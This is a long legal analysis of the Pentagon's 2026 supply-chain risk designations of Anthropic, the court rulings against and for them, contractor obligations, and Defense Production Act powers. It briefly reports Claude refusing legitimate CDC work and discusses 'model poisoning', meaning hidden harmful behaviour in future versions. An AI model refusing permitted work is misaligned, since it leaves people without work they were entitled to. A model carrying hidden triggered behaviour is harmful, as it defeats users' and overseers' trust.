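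These claims were wrong, because Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model. Michael did not describe how the company could technically have interfered. A conversation with Anthropic's engineers might have corrected the mistake, which is one reason the chance to reply matters.

Michael also described how he thought the risk had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then sought an approval role in operations, used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. None of these steps involved changing the software. Michael treated them as evidence of what Anthropic might later do, so his case depended on the claim that the company was able to do it.

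The government soon moved away from that claim in court. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", or harmful behaviour hidden in a future version.

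Model poisoning is a more plausible danger than remote sabotage, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have avoided this risk by keeping the old version or switching vendors. The Pentagon's lawyers did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found tampering.

During the case, the government also submitted as evidence a leaked message in which Amodei told his staff that the safety terms of OpenAI's Pentagon deal were "safety theater". The article that published the message is dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his determinations, so the leak may have deepened the Pentagon's distrust but cannot explain the original decision.

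### What a contractor has to do

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all departmental systems and networks within 180 days. Officials were also to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The order appears to go beyond Section 3252, which protects national security systems and excludes equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally to its work.

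According to Mondaq, under the FASCSA rules a company must remove Anthropic's products or certify that it doesn't use them only after a Pentagon contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, gives specific written direction. The officer can do this by amending an invitation to bid or modifying an existing contract, but an internal memorandum alone does not bind a contractor.

Consider a company that maintains a parts-tracking program for the Air Force. It uses Claude as a search assistant inside the program, as a coding tool for the engineers who maintain it, and in its own human-resources office. If a contracting officer applies the FASCSA order, the three uses have different consequences:

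- The search assistant has to go, because the company supplies it to the government as part of the contract.
- The engineers must stop using Claude on this program, because the ban also covers tools used to perform the contract.
- The human-resources office can probably continue, since the order does not automatically cover unrelated business. The company should keep records that show the separation.

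A waiver could permit either of the barred uses. Without one, the company must also check whether its subcontractors and suppliers use Claude to support the contract.

When a company bids for new work under the order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it will not provide or use the banned products. After winning the contract, it must periodically check the System for Award Management, the government's online register of contractors and exclusions. If it finds that an Anthropic product was provided to the government or used in the work, it must report this.

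Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on Anthropic-assisted work already built into their products. An engineer can stop using Claude in an afternoon, but finding and replacing all the code it helped write in the year before the ban could take far longer.

The Pentagon had asked contractors earlier in 2026 to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review advises companies to treat the FASCSA order as an active requirement and to check the scope of any certificate that a customer or prime contractor requests. The advice is sensible because a prime contractor may ask for a broader promise than the government requires. A small supplier might then give up Claude everywhere to keep the work, and the effect would begin to resemble the boycott that the court blocked.

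### What remains in force

The California court's permanent injunction left only the FASCSA designation in effect. To challenge such an exclusion, a company must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic did so on 9 March, the same day it filed the California case.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the petition. On 4 June, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The designation remained in place, and the court upheld it on 25 September. The judges found that the Pentagon had failed to follow FASCSA's advance procedures but treated the error as harmless, Mondaq reports.

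Administration officials disagreed publicly about Anthropic's standing. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defence industry (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

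Michael was right that a designation still applied, but by then its only legal basis was FASCSA. His mention of the whole defence industry could also mislead contractors, because the order applies to individual contracts and does not forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other work.

FASCSA requires the Pentagon to review its determination every year, so the first review should be due by early March 2027. The department could lift the exclusion then, whatever happens in court. Under current law, the power to make such exclusions expires at the end of 2033.

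## What legal defences does a vendor have against retaliation?

A company penalised by the US government can ask a court to undo the penalty. The First Amendment protects it from punishment for what it says in public. The Fifth Amendment entitles it to a fair procedure before officials damage its reputation and take away a legal right. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside a decision that exceeds an agency's powers or has no reasonable explanation. Winning removes the penalty, but the agency can still buy from someone else.

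Anthropic used all of these defences. It had to bring two cases because challenges to a FASCSA exclusion go straight to the D.C. Circuit, while most other challenges start in a district court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on the FASCSA designation.

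| Ground | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won | Lost |
| Due process | Won | Lost |
| Excess of statutory authority | Won | Lost |
| Arbitrary action | Won | Lost |
| Unauthorised sanctions by agencies | Won against nine agencies | Not at issue |
| President exceeded his powers | Lost | Not at issue |

### The orders before judgment

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. It stopped the government from carrying out any of the three measures and restored the situation as it was on the morning of 27 February. On 2 April, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. It did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

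Anthropic asked for a similar suspension in Washington on 11 March, but the judges refused, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Because this reasoning compared the harms to each side, it did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

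Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson heard argument on 19 May. Katsas was willing to set aside the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but still worried that the model was unpredictable. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

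The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that AI models in general are opaque. If opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI developer, so the government needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

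Two days after the hearing, the court asked for more written argument. In June it joined the case to a second petition, which Anthropic apparently filed because the Pentagon had reconsidered its decision and refused to change it. After Lin's August judgment, the government told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

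### Retaliation for speech

To win a retaliation claim, a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for what the government did. If the company proves all three, the government must show that it would have done the same without the retaliatory motive, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

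Suppose a city cancels a caterer's contract a week after she criticises the mayor. If she had also failed a hygiene inspection, the city could defend itself by showing that it drops every caterer who fails one. The city would probably lose if other caterers had failed inspections but kept their contracts.

Judge Lin held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Pentagon and the public what its limits were and why it had them. She rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a refusal to accept a contract term, citing *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated bargaining between a state and a public-sector union as a matter of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies told the court that the measures threatened to stifle professional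 debate about AI's risks.

Lin based her finding of motive on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump had accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She read "strong-arm" as a complaint about public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Michael's risk memorandum, the official justification for the designation, also complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, so the government could not dismiss the complaint as a stray remark on social media.

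The government's best answer was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that officials acted only after it refused the "any lawful use" clause. The government said officials would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without harming its standing. Nothing in the record showed the Pentagon describing the company as untrustworthy until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement.

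The government also argued that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating, but Lin thought the continued talks made the public punishment look more like retaliation.

According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but the majority found no link between the speech and the action. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential to national security, and had the authority to exclude a supplier for that reason. On this account, Anthropic's claim failed before the government had to prove what it would have done if Anthropic had not spoken.

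Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February gives the majority's view some support. He told Anthropic to sign a clause by a deadline, and nothing in the undisputed account of the meeting suggests that he asked it to stop talking to the press. If Anthropic had signed that week, it would probably have averted the announcement. But Michael wrote that Anthropic's conduct in the press had increased the risk. Both the refusal and the publicity seem to have influenced the decision, so it matters who has to prove what would have happened without the publicity.

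The courts were also considering different measures. The Pentagon might well have kept a company out of its subcontracts over a silent refusal. A silent refusal is much less likely to have led the president to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. This partly reconciles the two rulings, but it does not explain why the Section 3252 designation was retaliation when the FASCSA designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day, was not.

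### The balance for contractors

In *Umbehr* (1996), which arose after a Kansas county ended a contract, the Supreme Court extended the *Pickering* test from public employees to independent contractors. The contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action against it. The government can then win by showing that its legitimate interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

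Lin held that the test did not apply to measures this broad, but she applied it anyway. The government argued that Anthropic had only objected to a single contract. Lin answered that the company was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, which is plainly a matter of public concern.

The government had an interest in protecting military systems from a supplier it no longer trusted. Lin accepted that national security carries great weight, but found that the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk of sabotage. The government had also acted as if it did not believe in the risk. Since April it had been discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, and senior White House officials had met Amodei about it.

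A retaliation claim would be much harder to win against an administration that excluded a critic in neutral language, after a proper review. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to find retaliation in an executive order that had a genuine national-security purpose, although talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves.

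At the summer hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could constitutionally end a contract just to silence a critic of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to answer either way. Lin treated that response as a warning, because a government that can penalise any critic it says it distrusts has little need to prove a security risk.

### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make a benefit depend on someone giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. The Court distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme.

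An "any lawful use" clause looks more like a permitted condition. It governs what the Pentagon may do with a product it is buying, and Anthropic could have signed it and kept campaigning for a ban on mass surveillance. The company said that removing its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", but selling a product does not usually mean endorsing everything the customer does with it.

The doctrine would help a vendor more if an agency made public silence a condition of a contract, or insisted on changing the answers a model gives to private customers. A demand to retrain the model would also raise the question of whether choosing a model's behaviour is a form of speech. Lin decided the case on retaliation, so she did not need the doctrine. She also left open Anthropic's claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

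### Due process before a stigmatising exclusion

A company claiming a breach of due process must first identify something the Constitution protects. Damage to reputation alone is not enough, but under the "stigma-plus" rule the company can succeed if the government also takes away a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied the rule to notices that named people as excessive drinkers and banned others from selling them alcohol.

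Lin found both elements. Hegseth had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary, and the measures took away its right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as other companies. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March.

A court then weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of better procedures, and the government's interest in acting as it did. Officials must normally give notice and hear a reply before they act. They can postpone this in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if it knew a freeze was coming.

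Lin held that no such emergency existed, because the Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions of Claude. A reply from Anthropic could also have corrected Michael's mistake about deployed models. The government said Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin considered that inadequate without a strong reason for acting first.

Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. On 18 August, that court ruled in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and allowed a written reply before acting. Lin saw no principled reason to give an American software company less protection.

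A month later, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons, then let it object. Hegseth had also made the formal finding of urgency needed to exclude the company before hearing its objections.

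The six-month phase-out makes that finding hard to accept. The Pentagon could have allowed the usual 30 days for a reply and still removed Claude by the same date. Anthropic complained of this contradiction in March, when the department was requiring it to keep supplying a model that contractors could no longer use. The Pentagon could justify the slow removal by arguing that it would have been dangerous to remove the only model on its classified systems overnight, but that wouldn't explain why Anthropic had to wait until afterwards to be heard.

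Winning on procedure alone can also bring a vendor only limited relief. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so a vendor that proves it should have had a hearing may stay on the list while officials hold one.

### Acting beyond the statute

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest measure to defeat. The government conceded that no statute authorised it and argued only that a social-media post was not a final decision a court could review. Under the usual test, a decision is final if it completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Lin found that the post met both conditions because the Secretary himself issued it, in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. Officials therefore can't avoid review by announcing a penalty informally.

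Whether the designations stood depended on how each court read the relevant statute. Section 3252 deals with sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin held that a supplier does not become one when it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government asked for deference to its expertise in predicting risks, but Lin said even the greatest possible deference would not change the result, because the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

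FASCSA has broader wording, and the D.C. Circuit majority focused on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which it read to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of its reasons.

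The majority also deferred more to the government. As Steptoe describes the ruling, Hegseth's conclusion only had to be reasonable, and the court would resolve ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage".

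Both courts had evidence of a disagreement about an overseas military operation, but they seem to have interpreted it differently. The D.C. Circuit treated it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude that left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. Lin noted that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to another vendor, that the company took no action, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection. A judge who asks only whether an official could reasonably worry can rely on such an incident, but it is weak evidence that sabotage was likely.

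The strongest version of the government's case does not depend on bad faith by Anthropic. A commander has to know that a system will work, and a vendor's sincere objection can stop it just as an enemy's code can. Thayer filed the only amicus brief (an argument from an outsider to the case) that the docket lists in support of the Pentagon. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review, but argues that she underestimated what the Pentagon must be able to demand from the supplier of a critical system.

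This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call a contractual disagreement a supply-chain risk, particularly when Anthropic could not enforce its two restrictions on a deployed model. The CDC refusals show that training can make a model refuse legitimate work, but they came from the commercial version of Claude, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system.

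Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like Section 3252, required malicious intent. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had passed the law to deal with an American company openly building safety limits into its products. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk, but her quoted words and Steptoe's account both indicate she argued that it did not.

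The two rulings conflict less on this point than their results suggest. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or Lin's view that Anthropic had none. But if the majority's reading of FASCSA stands, losing Section 3252 will matter little to the government, since it can use FASCSA, the broader law, against the next vendor.

Vendors may still be able to challenge how officials apply a FASCSA exclusion. Steptoe reported that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor register, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even outside their government work, which may exceed its powers.

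### Arbitrary action and skipped procedure

An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A court may also reject a reason that is only a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census on the grounds it had offered.

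Officials may start with a preferred outcome, as the government noted by citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022), but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision. The Pentagon produced its analysis of Anthropic one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and completed the designation the next day. Lin also relied on the Pentagon's changing account of the risk and its failure to discuss any milder measure.

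Judge Lin allowed one piece of evidence from outside the official record, Michael's email of 4 March about a possible deal. Courts normally judge an agency on the documents it had when it decided, but they can look further if there are signs of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without the email. This makes the finding harder to overturn on appeal, because a higher court could exclude the email and still uphold the result.

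The courts disagreed most sharply about whether skipping required steps was harmless. Under the Ninth Circuit rule that Lin applied, an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. She could not conclude that the missing intelligence assessment or the unexplained rejection of alternatives met that test. According to the rehearing petition, the D.C. Circuit majority considered it harmless to omit FASCSA's advance procedures because they "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision".

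Some evidence supports the majority's prediction. Anthropic eventually put its case to the Pentagon, which kept the designation. But an official who has publicly called a decision final is less likely to be persuaded than one who has yet to decide. If a court excuses missing procedure because the official had already decided, it gives officials a reason to decide before following the procedure.

### The claims Anthropic lost and the final relief

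Anthropic argued that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because the company had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing, and because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She instead found the directive unlawful because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could give agencies a similar order for legitimate reasons.

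Anthropic also sued the agencies under a law that forbids them to impose sanctions without legal authority. The agencies said they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin ruled against nine of them, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and GSA, which had issued final orders because of the directive or Hegseth's decisions. She ruled for the Department of Health and Human Services, the Commerce Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA on this claim because the evidence showed only interim steps, but these five still lost on free speech and due process. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because Anthropic conceded that they had not taken part.

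Lin granted a declaration that the measures were unlawful, cancellation of Hegseth's decisions, and a permanent injunction, all to be set out in a separate order. The government argued that an injunction was unnecessary if she cancelled the designation. She replied that cancellation would not stop agencies from resuming Trump's directive or prevent further retaliation. Trump was not a party to the case, so the injunction applies to the agencies that would carry out his instructions.

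The injunction does not cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies. Lin refused to suspend her ruling for even a week, noting that the government had followed the preliminary injunction for five months and could not point to any harm.

The Ninth Circuit appeal was still on hold at the time. It concerned only the preliminary injunction, which the final judgment has superseded, so the government would ordinarily need to file a new appeal to overturn the permanent injunction. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, published after the September decision, reported no further action in the California case.

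### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The full court rehears a case (*en banc*) only if most of its active judges vote to do so, which they rarely do. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected to the lack of notice, said the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier due-process decisions, and said the majority had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

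*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling left American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations had raised a similar fear in California. TechNet (2026), an association of technology companies, and three other industry groups also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

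Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the rehearing request on 20 October. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI and was consistent with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Such a varied group may persuade judges that the case is important, but its arguments are mostly about policy, and the court has to decide what "manipulate" means and why Hegseth acted.

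The government said in its 18 November response that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek. Officials have indeed rarely used FASCSA, and few disputes will have a record like this one. But the majority's reading would cover any supplier that designs its product to refuse a task the government wants, as most large AI developers do. The question therefore looks significant, even if the majority answered it correctly.

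The appointing president's party only partly predicts how the judges ruled. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted in April that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who would have ruled for Anthropic.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These show that it is willing to intervene, but it is hard to judge the odds without knowing how many requests it refused. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Even if the court grants it, the designation will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges suspend it.

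## Can the Defense Production Act force a vendor to supply a model without restrictions?

A vendor can keep its restrictions if it accepts exclusion from government work. The Defense Production Act (DPA) could take that choice away, because it lets the president order a company to accept a contract and makes refusal a crime. The government has a fairly good case for using the DPA only to change contract terms, but a much weaker one for using it to demand a retrained model.

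### Priority and allocation

Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel. The first power lets the president put defence orders ahead of all others. An agency gives a contract a priority rating, and the supplier must fill it before its unrated orders. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* also lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of these orders by anyone he finds capable of the work.

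If an AI company's computers are full when the Pentagon places a rated order under the Act, the company must serve the Pentagon first, even if a bank that signed up earlier has to wait. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this priority power the Act's workhorse and notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. But it only gets the government the same product sooner, and the Pentagon already had Claude on its classified systems and wanted different terms.

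The second power, allocation, is broader. It lets the president decide how companies distribute goods, services and facilities, and do so "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. The government has barely used it since, according to research Rozenshtein cites by James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

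The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes a further condition on Title I. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt its civilian distribution. This test fits copper better than software, because a vendor can copy software without taking it from another customer. The computers that run a model can be scarce, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not about them.

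### When a supplier can refuse

Commerce Department regulations require a supplier to accept every rated order unless an exception applies. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms, according to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, which reproduces the rule.

Two exceptions matter for AI. A supplier can reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and it can reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment. A supplier that cannot deliver on time may also refuse, but must give the earliest date it could deliver.

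The Commerce Department can override these exceptions. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001) explains that the department's special directives outrank ordinary ratings and can compel a supplier to accept an order or rearrange its production. An AI vendor could therefore lose the regulation's protection within days, though it could still argue that the Act itself did not authorise the directive.

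Wilfully disobeying an order under the act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives might worry about prison. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Even a few days of compliance could matter, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses a deployed model and would not know whether officials had already used Claude in ways it forbids.

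A company that complies with the priority rules is not liable for damages or penalties for anything that results, directly or indirectly, from doing so. In the example above, the bank could not sue over its slow service. This protection is one of a few provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Customers and staff could still leave a vendor because they disliked what it had supplied.

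### Past uses, from copper to AI safety tests

When President Harry Truman signed the Act in 1950, it included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power and several others expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials therefore cannot simply use today's Act to seize a model's weights.

Later presidents used the Act mostly to get more of a product or get it sooner. The Associated Press lists several examples. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used it to keep electricity and gas flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, officials gave priority to contracts for food, bottled water and housing. Joe Biden used it in 2022 to speed up production of baby formula.

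The most useful precedent for forcing a company to make something new comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors, a carmaker, accept orders for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether the government could compel an unwilling company.

Biden first applied the Act to AI developers in an executive order of October 2023. The order required companies building the most powerful systems to tell the government about their training runs and model weights, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the companies would soon start sharing test results. Republicans objected, and Cathy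 McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (Axios, 2023). Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term, ending the duties it had imposed.

This history makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. A company can report a test result without changing what it sells or to whom.

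### The same model on new terms

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude unmodified but without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government could argue that it was requesting the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. It could place a rated order and have the Commerce Department override Anthropic's right to insist on its usual terms. Or it could rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

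Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service. If no customer can buy Claude without the two bans, then Claude without them is an item Anthropic does not supply. The rule against treating rated orders worse than others would not defeat this argument, because a vendor that imposes the same bans on everyone is not discriminating against the Pentagon. But Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for military customers, including to allow offensive cyber operations. It would have to explain why dropping two more clauses would create a new product when those earlier changes did not.

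Anthropic can also argue from the wording of the Act. The president can make a company accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a ban on mass surveillance does not affect whether the Pentagon's order is filled before others. On this view, the president can use the Act to force a company into a new contract but not to dictate all its terms. This is a good answer to a rated order, but it does not address the allocation power.

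Bullock said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. He is probably right if a court reads the words literally, but a judge might think Congress meant to let the president set conditions for sharing out scarce goods, not rewrite a software licence.

The major questions doctrine would support the narrower reading. Under it, courts doubt that Congress has given officials vast power through ambiguous words. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct private business. That argument is strongest here, because the company would be supplying something it already makes.

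Anthropic could also claim compelled speech, because the First Amendment generally forbids the government from forcing someone to express a message. The claim looks weak against an order that changes only the contract, since Claude would give the same answers as before.

### The same model without filters

An order to switch off filters falls between the two demands that Rozenshtein analyses. The vendor can leave a filter out without building anything new, which favours the government. A carmaker that disconnects a speed limiter is still delivering the same car. A vendor that already sells an unfiltered version to one customer would also struggle to claim it does not supply one. Anthropic is in roughly that position, because the monitoring on Claude Gov could not block anything.

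The vendor's case is better if it has only sold the model and its filters together. Customers of an online service receive only the output that passes the filters, and the vendor may never have tested the model without them. The vendor could fairly call the unfiltered version a different service. The Commerce Department could try to override that objection, but the Act would have to cover products a company does not ordinarily supply.

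The compelled-speech argument is also a little stronger. A filter controls which answers reach the user, much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some selection of content by algorithm is protected expression, although several justices doubted how far the principle goes. But a vendor that lets an official see an answer the official asked for is expressing much less of its own than a platform that arranges posts for the public.

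### A retrained model

If the Pentagon wanted Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, it might have to order Anthropic to retrain the model. Its best textual argument for such an order is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that they can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. The order to General Motors is consistent with that view.

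Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant to force companies to supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports him, since it normally lets a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell. The major questions doctrine also applies more strongly here, because the government would be claiming control over how a company designs its product.

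Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The point about terms of service also applies to the milder demand, so Dodge seems more sceptical of the government's position than Rozenshtein. The lack of precedent should make a court cautious but does not settle the matter, because a broadly worded statute can cover uses that no president has tried.

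Retraining would also raise a serious compelled-speech claim. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, the government would be forcing the company to build a model that expresses values it rejects. Legal scholars disagree about whether those decisions count as speech. The government could reasonably argue that Claude is not speaking to the public for Anthropic when it answers an analyst on a classified network, but Anthropic would still have to write the training material.

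Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a judge refused to compel Apple. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger legal position. However, the Act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so an order would bind the company but probably not its researchers, who could resign. A court might then have to judge whether a poorly retrained model was the best the remaining staff could do.

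### Essential and dangerous

Critics thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since a DPA order implies that the military needs a company's technology and a designation implies that the technology is too risky to use.

The government could reply that a product can be essential even when its supplier is unreliable. A town that depends on a single water company may fear that the owner will shut off the pumps. The town would then want to take control of the supply or, failing that, find another source quickly. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives, so he did not have to believe that both were appropriate at once.

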